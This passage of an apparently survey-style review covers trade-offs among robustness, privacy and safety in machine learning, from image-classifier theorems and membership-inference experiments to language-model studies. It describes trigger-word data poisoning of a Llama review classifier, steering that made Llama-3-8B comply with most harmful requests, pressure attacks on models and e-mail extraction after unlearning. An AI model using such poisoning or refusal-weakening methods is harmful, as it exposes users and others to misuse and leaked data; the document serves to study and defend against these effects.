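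An attacker who can shift every clue by up to 0.06 hardly affects the strong clue, but can move the centre of each weak clue to the wrong side, making their average wrong about 99.9% of the time. If each weak clue instead moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.06, the average is still right about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average therefore resists random noise well but fails against this attacker.

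A classifier that used only the strong clue would be right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. To do better, it must sometimes overrule the strong clue when the weak ones disagree, and the attacker exploits this. The strong clue is misleading in 5% of scans. A classifier with 99% accuracy can be wrong on at most 1% of all scans, so it must follow the weak clues in at least four-fifths of those misleading cases. The attack makes the other 95% of scans look just like them, so it gets at least four-fifths of these wrong too. At best it is right on one-fifth of 95%, or 19%. Tsipras and colleagues prove in general that, for this strong clue,

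accuracy under attack ≤ 19 × (1 − ordinary accuracy).

An ordinary accuracy of 96% limits accuracy under attack to 76%. More data doesn't help, since the conflict lies in the task itself.

Researchers dispute whether real tasks have this structure. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) examines four image datasets and reports that images from different classes differ by much more than the alterations attackers usually make. A classifier that is both accurate and robust must therefore exist for these datasets, because no permitted alteration can move an image from one class into the region of another.

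Training a model to be robust can make it less accurate even when a perfectly accurate and robust rule exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* for a case of linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Adding altered examples to the training data can increase the error on ordinary inputs, even if every added example has the correct answer. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), found in a simple example that this increase in error shrinks as the amount of training data grows. This suggests a remedy called robust self-training. A standard model learns from the labelled examples and then labels a large number of unlabelled ones, and a second model trains on all of them to resist alterations. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear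 regression without random errors in the data, this makes the model more robust without making it less accurate.

In practice, though, a learner may need an impossible amount of data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves a theorem it calls "No Free Robustness". For any training set size, there is a family of tasks on which every learning method averages less than 51% accuracy under attack, even though each task has a perfectly robust classifier and perfect accuracy on clean inputs is easy to learn. The same single feature gives the correct answer on clean inputs in all these tasks, so it is easy to learn, but a classifier that relies on it is not robust. The robust rule differs from task to task, and the training examples don't reveal it.

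*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) treats the conflict as a case of a more general one. A model's accuracy on altered inputs can be treated as its ordinary accuracy on a different collection of inputs, and a model that suits one collection may suit another badly. The "no free lunch" theorem guarantees that every model does badly on some collection but doesn't identify which one, so a hospital can't use the theorem to find out whether a model will do badly on the hospital's own altered scans.

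The replies weaken Tsipras and colleagues' result as a prediction about real classifiers, but the result still separates resistance to noise from resistance to attack, because the averaging classifier is accurate and resists noise but fails under attack. The failure here is an image classifier giving a wrong label. The result would apply to jailbreaks only if a language model decided whether to refuse by adding up many weak clues that a user could shift, and the theorem doesn't address whether language models do this.

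### Why rare cases favour memorization

Privacy can conflict with accuracy even when nobody attacks the model. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman argues that accuracy may require a learning algorithm to memorize the labels of some training examples, because real data often contain a "long tail" of many rare kinds of case. By Feldman's definition, the algorithm memorizes an example's label if the model gives that label when the example was in the training data but would be unlikely to give it otherwise.

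Suppose a hospital trains a model to diagnose patients from 10,000 records. Most patients have common conditions, but 2,000 rare patterns of symptoms each occur in one patient out of 10,000, so together they account for 20% of patients. Each pattern points to one of 100 diagnoses, and learning the diagnosis for one pattern doesn't help predict the diagnosis for any other. On average, about 740 of these patterns appear exactly once in the records, and about 7.4% of future patients will have one of them. If the model has memorized the single earlier case, it will diagnose these patients correctly. If it hasn't, it can only guess, and its overall error rate rises by about 7 percentage points.

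The model can't avoid this by memorizing only the useful cases, because a record whose pattern appears only once could be a typing error that will never recur or the first of many such patients. With a long tail, enough of these single cases recur to make memorizing them worthwhile. If most were errors, memorizing them could make the model worse.

Differential privacy limits memorization directly. If a model trained without a patient's record would guess the diagnosis correctly 1% of the time, training on the record with ε = 1 and δ = 0 can raise that to at most 2.7%. Nearly all of the 7 points remain lost. With ε = 5, the limit rises to 99%, which allows almost complete memorization. An attacker in the membership game could then ask for the patient's diagnosis and guess "member" whenever the answer was right.

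In this example, leakage resistance conflicts with error resistance, because patients with rare patterns are the unusual inputs on which the model is supposed to stay correct. Strong privacy would hardly reduce accuracy for patients with common conditions, whose diagnoses the model can learn from many records. It would reduce accuracy mainly for patients with rare conditions, who would also be harmed most by a leak.

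It is uncertain how far the argument extends. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports supporting experiments on image classification and language tasks, including those in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022). The survey also says it is unclear whether the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples are also useful because a model can combine them. For example, a model that has seen two rare conditions only separately might recognize a patient who has both.

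Feldman's definition concerns labels, so it doesn't show that a chat assistant must be able to recite its training documents. The hospital could also keep rare cases in a document store instead of in the model's weights, and check who is asking before the assistant reads them. This would make the access rules more important.

### When strict confidentiality prevents learning

Villa and colleagues prove a broader conflict. They conclude that a model secure in the strictest membership game, where the attacker is unsure about only one training example, can hardly do even simple classification, such as telling cats from dogs.

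The proof begins with *n* correctly labelled pictures of cats and dogs and switches the labels one at a time, until every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat". Neighbouring training sets differ in a single label, so telling them apart is an instance of the membership game. If the model is secure, each switch can change the model's answers only slightly. But a model that learns from its data must give opposite answers at the two ends of the sequence, so many tiny changes would have to add up to a complete reversal.

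Let *a* be the most by which any attacker's chance of guessing correctly exceeds one half. Villa and colleagues show that

accuracy ≤ 1/2 + *n* × *a*.

With 10,000 pictures and *a* = 0.00001, accuracy can't exceed 60%. If *a* is negligible, as cryptographers require, the model does barely better than a coin toss.

This conclusion does not apply to differential privacy with an ordinary parameter. When ε = 1, the attacker's limit of 73% allows *a* to be as high as 0.23. Villa and colleagues' formula then gives a limit of 96% for two pictures and more than 100% for three, so it rules out nothing for three or more pictures. With 10,000 pictures, it would rule something out only if ε were below about 0.0002. The private median, with 101 records and ε = 1, shows that an algorithm can have a meaningful privacy guarantee and still learn something useful.

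The two standards differ in how much influence they allow each record. If every record has practically no influence, all of them together have little. Differential privacy allows each record a small but real influence, so thousands of records that agree can determine the answer. This also explains why a model trained with differential privacy still learns common cases but may not learn the single rare cases in Feldman's argument.

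The proof also requires the model to do equally well if "cat" means dog and "dog" means cat, so it must learn what the names mean only from the protected examples. This matters in practice because a hospital's model could learn general medicine from published textbooks and need protection only for what it learns from patients. Villa and colleagues suggest removing confidential data before training or handling it separately, but a person or another model must first identify it.

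The first three entries below concern false training records, the next five altered inputs, and the last two what a model retains from its training data. None of the theorems deals with a user who persuades a system to break its rules.

| Theorem | Attacker | Main assumptions | Joins or divides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust estimators yield private ones (Hopkins and colleagues; Asi and colleagues) | Sees the published answer and may know every other record | Estimating numbers within a known range; enough records | Joins resistance to false records with training-data privacy |
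| Private estimators are robust (Georgiev and Hopkins) | Falsifies records after seeing them all | Very low failure rate; δ zero or tiny | Joins the same two |
| Equal best error for both goals (Asi and colleagues) | Either of the two above | Answer consists of one number or a few | Joins the two as tasks, though a robust method may lack privacy |
| Noise errors imply nearby errors (Ford and colleagues) | Alters a picture slightly | Gaussian noise; linear classifier if measured from the clean picture | Joins noise resistance with attack resistance, mainly in one direction |
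| Accuracy conflicts with attack resistance (Tsipras and colleagues) | Shifts every feature slightly | One strong clue and many weak ones | Divides |
| Separated classes allow both (*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*) | Alters a picture slightly | Classes further apart than the attacker can reach | Removes the conflict, but doesn't say how to learn the classifier |
| Self-training preserves accuracy (Raghunathan and colleagues) | Alters inputs within set limits | Linear regression without random errors | Joins |
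| "No Free Robustness" (*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*) | Alters inputs within set limits | Specially constructed tasks; limited training data | Divides |
| Rare cases require memorization (Feldman) | None | Long tail of unrelated rare cases | Divides accuracy on rare cases from strong training-data privacy |
| Strict confidentiality prevents learning (Villa and colleagues) | Knows all training examples but one | Attacker's edge far below 1/*n*; class names learned only from protected data | Divides, but not at ε = 1 |

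## Experiments on image classifiers

None of those theorems predicts how a particular defence will affect a particular neural network. Researchers first measured this on image classifiers, mainly between 2019 and 2021. They trained networks on the same pictures, some with a defence and some without, and tested whether the defended networks were weaker in some other respect. If only the defence differs, it must have caused any change, at least for that network and those pictures. The experiments cover adversarial examples, ordinary distortions and leaks of training data, but not jailbreaks, because image classifiers have no conduct rules to break.

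### Robust networks that leak more

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested whether defences against adversarial examples make membership inference easier. They used 2,414 portraits of 38 people (Yale Face), 70,000 small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR10). The defences had to withstand an attacker who could change every pixel by up to 8/255 of the full brightness range in the portraits and colour photographs, and by up to a tenth of it in the clothing pictures.

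Three of the six defences generate adversarial examples during training. Plain adversarial training uses only these altered pictures. Distributional adversarial training replaces the fixed limit on alterations with a penalty that grows with their size. Difference-based adversarial training also uses the original pictures and penalizes the network if an alteration changes its output. The other three are verifiable defences, which calculate an upper limit on the error that any permitted alteration could cause and train the network to lower it. One calculates this limit by solving a simplified optimization problem (duality). The other two, abstract interpretation and interval bounds, track a range of pixel values through the network.

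The simplest membership attack guesses "member" if the network's confidence in a picture's correct label is above a threshold. Song and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best, to measure the worst case. They also invented two attacks for robust networks. One alters the picture before checking the confidence, and the other uses the worst-case confidence that a verifiable defence calculates. Half the test pictures were members, so blind guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the best attack's accuracy.

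| Training method | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| Plain adversarial training | 68.8% | 64.5% | 75.7% |
| Distributional | 64.1% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Difference-based | 65.6% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| Verifiable, duality | 64.5% | 50.6% | Not tested |
| Verifiable, abstract interpretation | 67.1% | 50.8% | Not tested |
| Verifiable, interval bounds | 76.1% | 52.7% | Not tested |

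On CIFAR10, plain adversarial training raised the attacker's advantage from 0.15 to 0.51. It also raised the advantage outside image classification, from 0.11 to 0.20 in a network that recognized activities such as walking from smartphone sensor data.

Song and colleagues conclude that all six defences increase leakage, but on Fashion-MNIST the three verifiable ones reduced it. They attribute this to the networks not having learned their training pictures well enough to reveal them. To test this, they trained a network with the duality-based defence on a fifth of CIFAR10, which is easier to fit. The attack's accuracy rose from 71.5% without the defence to 78.5% with it. When they trained the network to resist larger alterations, it fit the training pictures less well and the attack's accuracy fell to 72.7%.

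### Why fitting the surroundings gives members away

Adversarial training takes a training image, searches for the permitted change that most increases the network's error, and adjusts the weights so that the network labels the changed image correctly. After many repetitions, the network is right almost everywhere in a small region around that image. Doing this for thousands of images requires fitting the decision boundary closely around each one, which gives each image more influence on the finished network. The procedure never trains on the regions around images outside the training set, and those images are only partly protected.

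With plain adversarial training on CIFAR10, the network gave the right label to 96.1% of attacked training pictures but only 46.6% of attacked test pictures. An attacker could alter a picture and guess that it was in the training set if the network still labelled it correctly. This rule would be right for 96.1% of training pictures and 53.4% of test pictures. The average, 74.7%, is almost as good as the best attack in the table. The rule would be useless against the ordinary network, which got every attacked picture wrong.

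Several variations support this explanation. When Song and colleagues removed a few training pictures and retrained, the robust network's confidence in those pictures changed more than the ordinary network's did. Using adversarial examples for only half the training pictures reduced the membership attack's accuracy from 75.7% to 67.2%. The size of the alterations mattered too:

| Largest change per pixel | Attacked training pictures labelled correctly | Attacked test pictures labelled correctly | Membership attack accuracy |
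|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2/255 | 99.99% | 82.2% | 66.5% |
| 4/255 | 99.9% | 70.0% | 72.4% |
| 8/255 | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |

Larger networks leaked more because they could fit more of the altered training images. A network with twice the basic number of channels per layer could fit the training data with changes of up to 2/255, but changes of up to 8/255 required eight times the basic number.

If the gap between training and test pictures causes the leak, narrowing it should reduce the leak. Song and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty that pushes the network to process original and altered pictures in similar ways. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on attacked test pictures rose from 68.1% to 78.7%, and the membership attack's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 51.5%. That network was far more robust than the ordinary one and leaked less, but it was less accurate on unaltered pictures (87.0% compared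 with 92.2%). On Yale Face, the same penalty only reduced the attack's accuracy to 63.1%, well above the 55.9% it reached on the ordinary network.

So the conflict is not inevitable, although Song and colleagues left open whether it would persist in future defences. According to *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020), Jamie Hayes later proved that an adversarially trained model can be either more or less vulnerable to membership inference than an ordinary one, depending on how much data it learns from and how large the alterations are.

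Membership attacks have improved since 2019. Song and colleagues mostly used one confidence threshold for all pictures, but a network can be confident about an easy picture it has never seen. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) explains that setting a separate threshold for each picture makes the attack much better. The leading method, LiRA, trains many similar networks with and without a given picture and checks which group the target network resembles. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) found that on CIFAR10, a simple attack with one threshold beat chance on average but could confidently identify almost no members. The 2019 percentages are therefore better evidence of a rise in average leakage than of any one person's exposure.

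The overfitting explanation has held up better. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success is strongly related to the gap between a network's test error and training error.

### Private training and false signs of strength

The reverse experiment starts with a privacy defence and measures resistance to adversarial examples. The usual way to train a network with differential privacy is DP-SGD. Ordinary training calculates how each picture would change the weights, averages these changes over a small batch and applies the result. DP-SGD shrinks any picture's contribution that exceeds a limit *C*, then adds random noise with standard deviation σ × *C* to the total to hide the effect of any single picture.

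Tursynbek and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits, using σ = 1.3 and *C* = 1 for the private one, which gives an ε below 5. Private training reduced accuracy on clean digits only from 99.1% to 96.5%. But when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1, accuracy was 60.9% for the private network and 80.4% for the ordinary one. The private network's nearest decision boundary was also about 16% closer to the digits on average, so a smaller change could cause a mistake.

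Surprisingly, they also found that the private network seemed to become more resistant to strong attacks at large values of *C*. They concluded that privacy and robustness need not conflict in every setting.

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, argue that this strength was probably an illusion. Many attacks calculate the gradient, which is how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the network's error, and change the picture accordingly. In the private networks, many of these gradients were zero and others were extremely large, so they were no use for choosing how to change the picture. This problem, called *gradient masking*, can make such an attack fail even when the network is easy to fool.

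They therefore used an attack that needs only the network's answers. It starts from a picture that the network gets wrong and moves it towards the original as long as the answer stays wrong. The table shows how often the attack on one of their two network designs found a wrongly classified picture within a distance of 1 of the original.

| Training | Noise σ | Limit *C* | Attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
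| Ordinary | None | None | 19.1% |
| Limit without noise | 0 | 10 | 17.0% |
| Private | 1.3 | 1 | 21.6% |
| Private | 1.3 | 10 | 86.9% |
| Private | 2 | 10 | 98.3% |

The answer-only attack fooled the network with σ = 2 almost every time. This network was one of those that had looked strong, because the gradient attack stopped improving after about ten steps.

The table also suggests that the privacy guarantee itself does not weaken the network. The noise grows in proportion to *C*, so the guarantee depends on σ and not on *C*. The two networks with σ = 1.3 are equally private by the mathematical definition, but the attack succeeded four times as often when *C* was 10. An engineer could avoid much of the damage here by choosing a smaller *C*.

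This choice did not remove the problem on the other design, where every private network was easier to fool than the ordinary network within a distance of 1. The attack succeeded at least 36.3% of the time on each private network, compared with 27.5% on the ordinary one. Within a distance of 2, though, private networks with *C* = 1 did slightly better than the ordinary network on both designs.

Later theory also suggests that privacy noise can make networks more vulnerable to attack. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) draws this conclusion from a bound it derives on the error of two-layer networks under attack. But Bu and Zhang (2023) found that private training can produce robust networks with the right settings. Anyone who trains a private network therefore has to measure its robustness, preferably with at least one attack that does not use gradients.

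*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) also misreports some of these figures. Citing Boenisch and colleagues, it reports that private training, which is meant to make membership inference harder, raised its success rate from 19% to 95%. Those figures are success rates for adversarial examples.

According to the same paper, adding both defences at once is difficult because adversarial training uses several altered versions of each picture, and the privacy calculation has to account for the influence of them all. This also makes training slower and uses more memory.

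### Fog, blur and noise

Resistance to fog or a blurred lens is error resistance, because nobody chooses these conditions to fool a network. Ford and colleagues had already found that adversarial training could make classifiers worse in fog. Tursynbek and colleagues similarly report that a benchmark of 31 software-made corruptions of handwritten digits greatly reduces the accuracy of even adversarially robust networks. They conclude that resistance to crafted alterations does not transfer to common corruptions.

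Their own measurements on this benchmark show that one change in training can affect different kinds of error unevenly. The two networks are the ones with 99.1% and 96.5% accuracy on clean digits.

| Digits | Ordinary network | Private network | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 99.1% | 96.5% | 2.6 |
| Speckle noise | 98.3% | 95.6% | 2.8 |
| Motion blur | 95.9% | 85.9% | 10.0 |
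| Crafted changes of up to 0.1 per pixel | 80.4% | 60.9% | 19.6 |
| Fog | 91.6% | 27.0% | 64.6 |
| Changed brightness | 96.7% | 27.6% | 69.1 |
| Average over the corruption benchmark | 90.7% | 74.7% | 16.0 |

Private training hardly affected resistance to random noise but almost destroyed resistance to fog. A buyer who tested only with random noise would have concluded that the private network was nearly as dependable as the ordinary one. Error resistance is therefore more than one property, even in a task as simple as reading digits. Simulated fog is only a stand-in for natural changes, such as a hospital switching to a different scanner.

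### A grid of defences and risks

The survey *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) arranges these side effects in a grid of seven defences and eight risks. The risks include model theft and discrimination, as well as attacks on inputs and training data. The table below covers five of the defences and three of the risks.

| Defence | Adversarial examples | Membership inference | Reconstruction of training data |
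|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Less risk | More | More |
| Removing unusual training records | Less | More | Not studied |
| Differential privacy | More, with exceptions | Less | Less |
| Training for equal treatment of groups | More | More | Not studied |
| Publishing explanations of outputs | More | More | More |

None of these five defences reduces the risk from both adversarial examples and membership inference. This is evidence against a shared remedy, though Song and colleagues' extra penalty on Fashion-MNIST did reduce both risks. Unusual records are the easiest to identify as members, but removing them fails because the retrained model memorizes other records, which then become easier to identify.

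Duddu and colleagues conjecture that overfitting and memorization explain these side effects. They define overfitting as the gap between a model's accuracy on training data and on new data. They measure memorization for each record separately, much as Feldman does. A model can do either without the other. For example, it may memorize a few odd records and still be as accurate on new data as on its training data.

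The conjecture leads to a method for predicting whether a defence will increase or decrease a risk. The method starts with a list of the factors that the defence and the risk have in common, such as the size of the model or how differently it treats training records and new ones. A factor predicts an increase in the risk if the defence and the risk both rise or both fall with it, and a decrease if one rises while the other falls.

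The factors often give conflicting predictions. Of the six factors that adversarial training and membership inference share, four predict that adversarial training will reduce membership inference, the opposite of what usually happens. The method gives the known result only if one decides that the model's different treatment of training records outweighs the other factors. Duddu and colleagues let an expert pick the dominant factor, but this makes it hard for any result to count against the method.

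They listed 14 combinations that nobody had studied and tested their predictions for two, using census records instead of images:

- **Equal treatment and reconstruction.** They predicted that training a model to treat groups equally would make it harder to reconstruct people's records from its outputs, but only if each record had few entries. With 10 entries per person, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, while the model's accuracy fell from 84% to 78%. With 20 or 30 entries there was practically no difference.
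- **Explanations and group proportions.** They predicted that published explanations would reveal facts about the training data as a whole. An attacker used explanations to tell whether 50% or 10% of the people in the data were women. With one method of explanation, the attacker was right 81% of the time for records with 15 entries but only 50% for records with 35. Larger models also leaked more, although their accuracy was about the same.

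Both predictions came true, but the experiments were not strong tests of the conjecture. The experiment on explanations compared the attack with blind guessing, not with an attack that used only the model's ordinary outputs. Neither experiment involved adversarial examples or membership inference, so they did not test the explanation for the trade-off that Song and colleagues found. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework suggests correlation, not causation.

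### Amulet

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library that runs many attacks and defences through one interface, to make such comparisons easier. It also uses the library to study three side effects that researchers had explored only partly or not at all.

The 2023 grid had left open whether adversarial training makes it easier to infer a person's race or sex from a model's outputs, though both shared factors suggested it would make this harder. On census data, the attacker's accuracy instead rose by about 2 percentage points, which Waheed and colleagues consider negligible. On photographs of faces, accuracy for race rose from 67% to as much as 72%, while accuracy for sex fell slightly. They drew no firm conclusion, partly because adversarial training had not made the face model very robust.

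They also tested whether two defences, adversarial training and removing unusual records, make a model easier to steal by training a copy on its outputs. Adversarial training often made the copy agree more closely with the original, but the effect varied between datasets. Removing unusual records made no meaningful difference. They conclude that the size and direction of side effects depend so much on the dataset, model and settings that developers need to measure them directly. This makes a universal trade-off less plausible than it may have seemed in 2019.

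Image results may not carry over to chat assistants. Song and colleagues' mechanism depends on a network learning to classify slightly altered versions of the same pictures whose presence in the training data is secret. A chat assistant usually learns to refuse from a separate set of examples, so strengthening its refusals need not make it depend more on the patient records or web pages in its other training data. Testing whether it does would require experiments on language models.

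Waheed and colleagues' newest experiment uses a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, but as a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. An attacker plants training sentences that contain a trigger word and carry a chosen label, so that the trained model gives that label to any sentence containing the trigger. DP-SGD was designed for privacy, but it also limits how much each planted sentence can affect the model.

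| Planted sentences out of 67,349 | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, private training with ε = 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% |

This fits Georgiev and Hopkins' theorem about false records, though the protection against 67 planted sentences goes well beyond what their formula guarantees. This protection lowered ordinary accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

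Private training can therefore make a model more resistant to one kind of attack and less resistant to another. It protected the review classifier against a few planted training sentences, but it made most of the digit classifiers easier to fool with altered pictures.

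## Experiments on language models

Researchers can test whether training a language model to refuse harmful requests makes it leak more data or answer less accurately. They could not test this on image classifiers, which, unlike chat assistants, have no conduct rules. Some researchers have also tried to improve several of these properties with a single kind of training.

### Side effects of a single defence

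Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, which they revised in 2026, compared 32 defended models with their undefended originals. Each defence aimed to reduce harmful content, social bias or leaks of private information. They scored the models on nine risks, three in each area:

- **Harm:** toxic language, compliance with harmful instructions, and over-refusal.
- **Bias:** failing to recognize stereotypes, agreeing with them, and answering questions that assume them.
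- **Privacy:** poor judgement about privacy norms, answers to direct requests for private information, and e-mail addresses that an attacker could extract.

The researchers compared each defended model with its original in five matched pairs of runs, looking only at risks the defence did not target. They excluded comparisons in which the risk started near zero and barely changed. The change in risk was statistically significant in 128 of the remaining 166 comparisons (77.1%).

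| Models | Comparisons | Harmful side effects | Helpful side effects | No clear change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 18 that Meng's group trained | 97 | 42 | 37 | 18 |
| 14 that other developers had published | 69 | 41 | 8 | 20 |

Harmful and helpful side effects were almost equally common in the models that Meng's group trained under matched conditions. The overall finding that most side effects are harmful therefore depends heavily on the published models. Those models differ in origin and training settings, so the comparison can't show why they did worse.

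The side effects also depended on what the defence targeted. Among the 18 matched models, defences against bias had 22 harmful side effects and 8 helpful ones, while defences against harmful content had 9 harmful and 17 helpful ones.

Meng and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and a published version of it that had undergone safe unlearning, which trains a model to lose hazardous knowledge. Both versions refused every direct request for private information. The researchers also showed each version a few real names with their addresses from the Enron e-mail collection and asked it to complete another. The share of correct addresses was 33.8% before unlearning and 54.1% after, an increase that direct requests alone would not have revealed.

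The defence is very unlikely to have taught the model new email addresses, so it presumably made the model more likely to complete the pattern. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses, since office email addresses are often based on the person's name.

This conflict between refusing and leaking does not appear in every case. Safe unlearning increased extraction in two of the three matched models and left it almost unchanged in the third. Another defence against harmful content, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, reduced extraction in all three. The effect of a privacy defence called NPO on refusal also varied. It raised compliance with harmful instructions from 37% to 50% in a Llama model with 1 billion weights, but lowered it from 47% to 41% in one with 8 billion.

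### How much the 77.1% can bear

If no defence had any side effects, 166 tests at the 5% level would produce about eight false alarms, far fewer than 128. A bigger problem is that all five runs used the same trained copy of the model. They differed in their random seeds, which change the words a model happens to pick. The tests therefore show that one defended copy differs from its original, but not that the same defence would have the same side effect if it were trained again.

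The scores also varied so little between runs that very small changes could count as significant. For example, one defence reduced errors in recognizing stereotypes from 59.0% to 57.9%, which counts as a helpful side effect. In the Mistral case, the five runs had no measurable spread. The increase for Mistral is large enough to matter anyway, but it comes from a single trained copy.

Meng and colleagues partly addressed the problem by giving four models a similar amount of ordinary training on mathematics word problems. In two cases, this training reduced the risk that the defence had increased. In the other two, it increased the risk by 10% and 20%, compared with 36% and 56% for the defence. Extra training alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole change in these four cases, which they chose because the side effects were harmful.

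The models were all small (1 to 13 billion parameters), and most belong to families that newer ones have replaced. None of the nine scores measures error resistance. The group also tested the matched models' general knowledge, which fell by at most 2.4 percentage points, but a model can do well on cleanly written questions and still misread a misspelled drug name.

### Neurons with opposite effects

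To look for a mechanism, Meng and colleagues studied individual neurons, the units in a network whose activity varies with the input. They chose seven combinations of a model, a defence and a side effect, and estimated which neurons in each most affected a telltale word, such as "Sure" at the start of a reply to a harmful request. They did this separately for the risk the defence targeted and the risk it changed by accident, then kept the neurons that appeared on both lists.

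They then raised and lowered the activity of each shared neuron. In every combination, between 30 and 185 neurons had opposite effects on the two risks.

In the 1-billion-weight Llama model, the privacy defence raised the probability of "Sure" from 23.8% to 30.9%. Restoring 83 of these neurons to their original activity lowered the probability to 24.1%, while restoring similar neurons chosen at random had almost no effect. Across the five combinations with a harmful side effect, this procedure reversed between 21.5% and 94.8% of the increase.

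This suggests a remedy, which the paper calls conflict-aware freezing. During defence training, the weights attached to the conflicting neurons stay fixed while the rest of the model learns as usual. With freezing, the same Llama model's compliance with harmful instructions rose from 37.1% to 41.9%, instead of to 50.2%. Freezing offset between 35% and 196% of the increase in the five cases (a figure above 100% means the risk ended up lower than before the defence). Each defence still met its target, and general-knowledge scores stayed within 0.7 points of the original model's.

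These interventions are better evidence of a shared cause than the side effects alone, because changing a few neurons changed the outcome. They also show that a shared cause can produce a conflict. But engineers can use the remedy only if they already know which two risks to compare, and none of the five cases involved extracting e-mail addresses.

### Training on what people prefer

Most chat assistants also go through training that is not aimed at any one risk. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested how RLHF affects five other qualities. They trained four models, with up to 7 billion weights each, on about 100,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make assistants helpful and harmless.

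In training, the models first learned to imitate the preferred answers, then learned from the contrast between preferred and rejected ones. The table gives average relative changes.

| Quality | Change after both stages | Stage with most of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to recognize immoral acts | Down 31% | Both contributed |
| Toxic language | Almost none | Imitation slightly worse, contrast slightly better |
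| Correct answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | Down 25% | Imitation |
| Revealing information that the user had asked to keep private | Up 12% | Contrast |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | Up 150% | Imitation |

Truthfulness and privacy both got worse, but mostly at different stages of training. Someone who compared only the original and finished models would see both decline and might infer a common cause. Li and colleagues suggest that learning from comparisons made the models more likely to follow the latest request, even when it contradicted an earlier request for secrecy.

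The researchers expected similar trends in larger models but did not test any. Their dataset contained no examples chosen to protect privacy or truthfulness, though developers can add such examples. The results therefore show that training for general helpfulness and harmlessness doesn't automatically improve privacy or truthfulness, but they don't show that it must damage either.

Newer models still give way to pressure from users. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song and colleagues, 2026) added commands, insults, conditional approval and denials of reality to multiple-choice questions. This made answers less accurate, and more advanced models were sometimes more susceptible. The experiment involved no training, so it can't show that RLHF caused the weakness.

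### Truthfulness against refusal

Making a language model more truthful can also make it easier to misuse. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found that two existing methods for making models more truthful both caused Llama-3-8B to comply with more harmful requests.

They then tried a simpler intervention. They trained a small addition to the model to give false answers, which yielded a direction in the model's internal activity associated with falsehood. Pushing the activity the opposite way made the model's answers more truthful. The table shows how stronger pushes affected truthfulness and responses to two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and StrongREJECT.

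| Push towards truthfulness | Correct answers | Unsafe replies, AdvBench | Unsafe replies, StrongREJECT |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

A push of 5 nearly doubled the number of correct answers, but the model then gave unsafe replies to most harmful requests. A strong push in any direction might weaken refusals, so the table alone doesn't prove that truthfulness was responsible. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore examined the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads contributed both to false answers and to refusals. Interfering with the 20 heads with the most overlap made the model comply with many more harmful requests.

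But they could avoid the conflict when they improved the model by further training. They identified the refusal-specific patterns in the shared heads, and removed any part of each training update that would change those patterns. The table shows the result of training on common-sense questions, with and without this protection.

| Llama-3-8B | Correct common-sense answers | Unsafe replies, AdvBench |
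|---|---:|---:|
| Before further training | 45.8% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary low-cost training | 80.8% | 2.9% |
| Training with refusal protected | 82.7% | 0.6% |

Under a different way of scoring the test of common misconceptions, the protected model also did slightly better than the original, with 36.5% compared with 34.8%. One ability can therefore improve without weakening the other, even if they share components. The evidence comes from two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The method also needs a separate tool to identify the refusal patterns, which Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge may limit its use on larger models.

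### Ignoring irrelevant framing

Some researchers treat flattery and jailbreaks as the same failure. Models often agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong, a habit called sycophancy. A jailbreak similarly adds material, such as a fictional setting, that shouldn't change the answer. *Position* (2026), an essay in favour of training models for self-consistency, writes the requirement as

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*),

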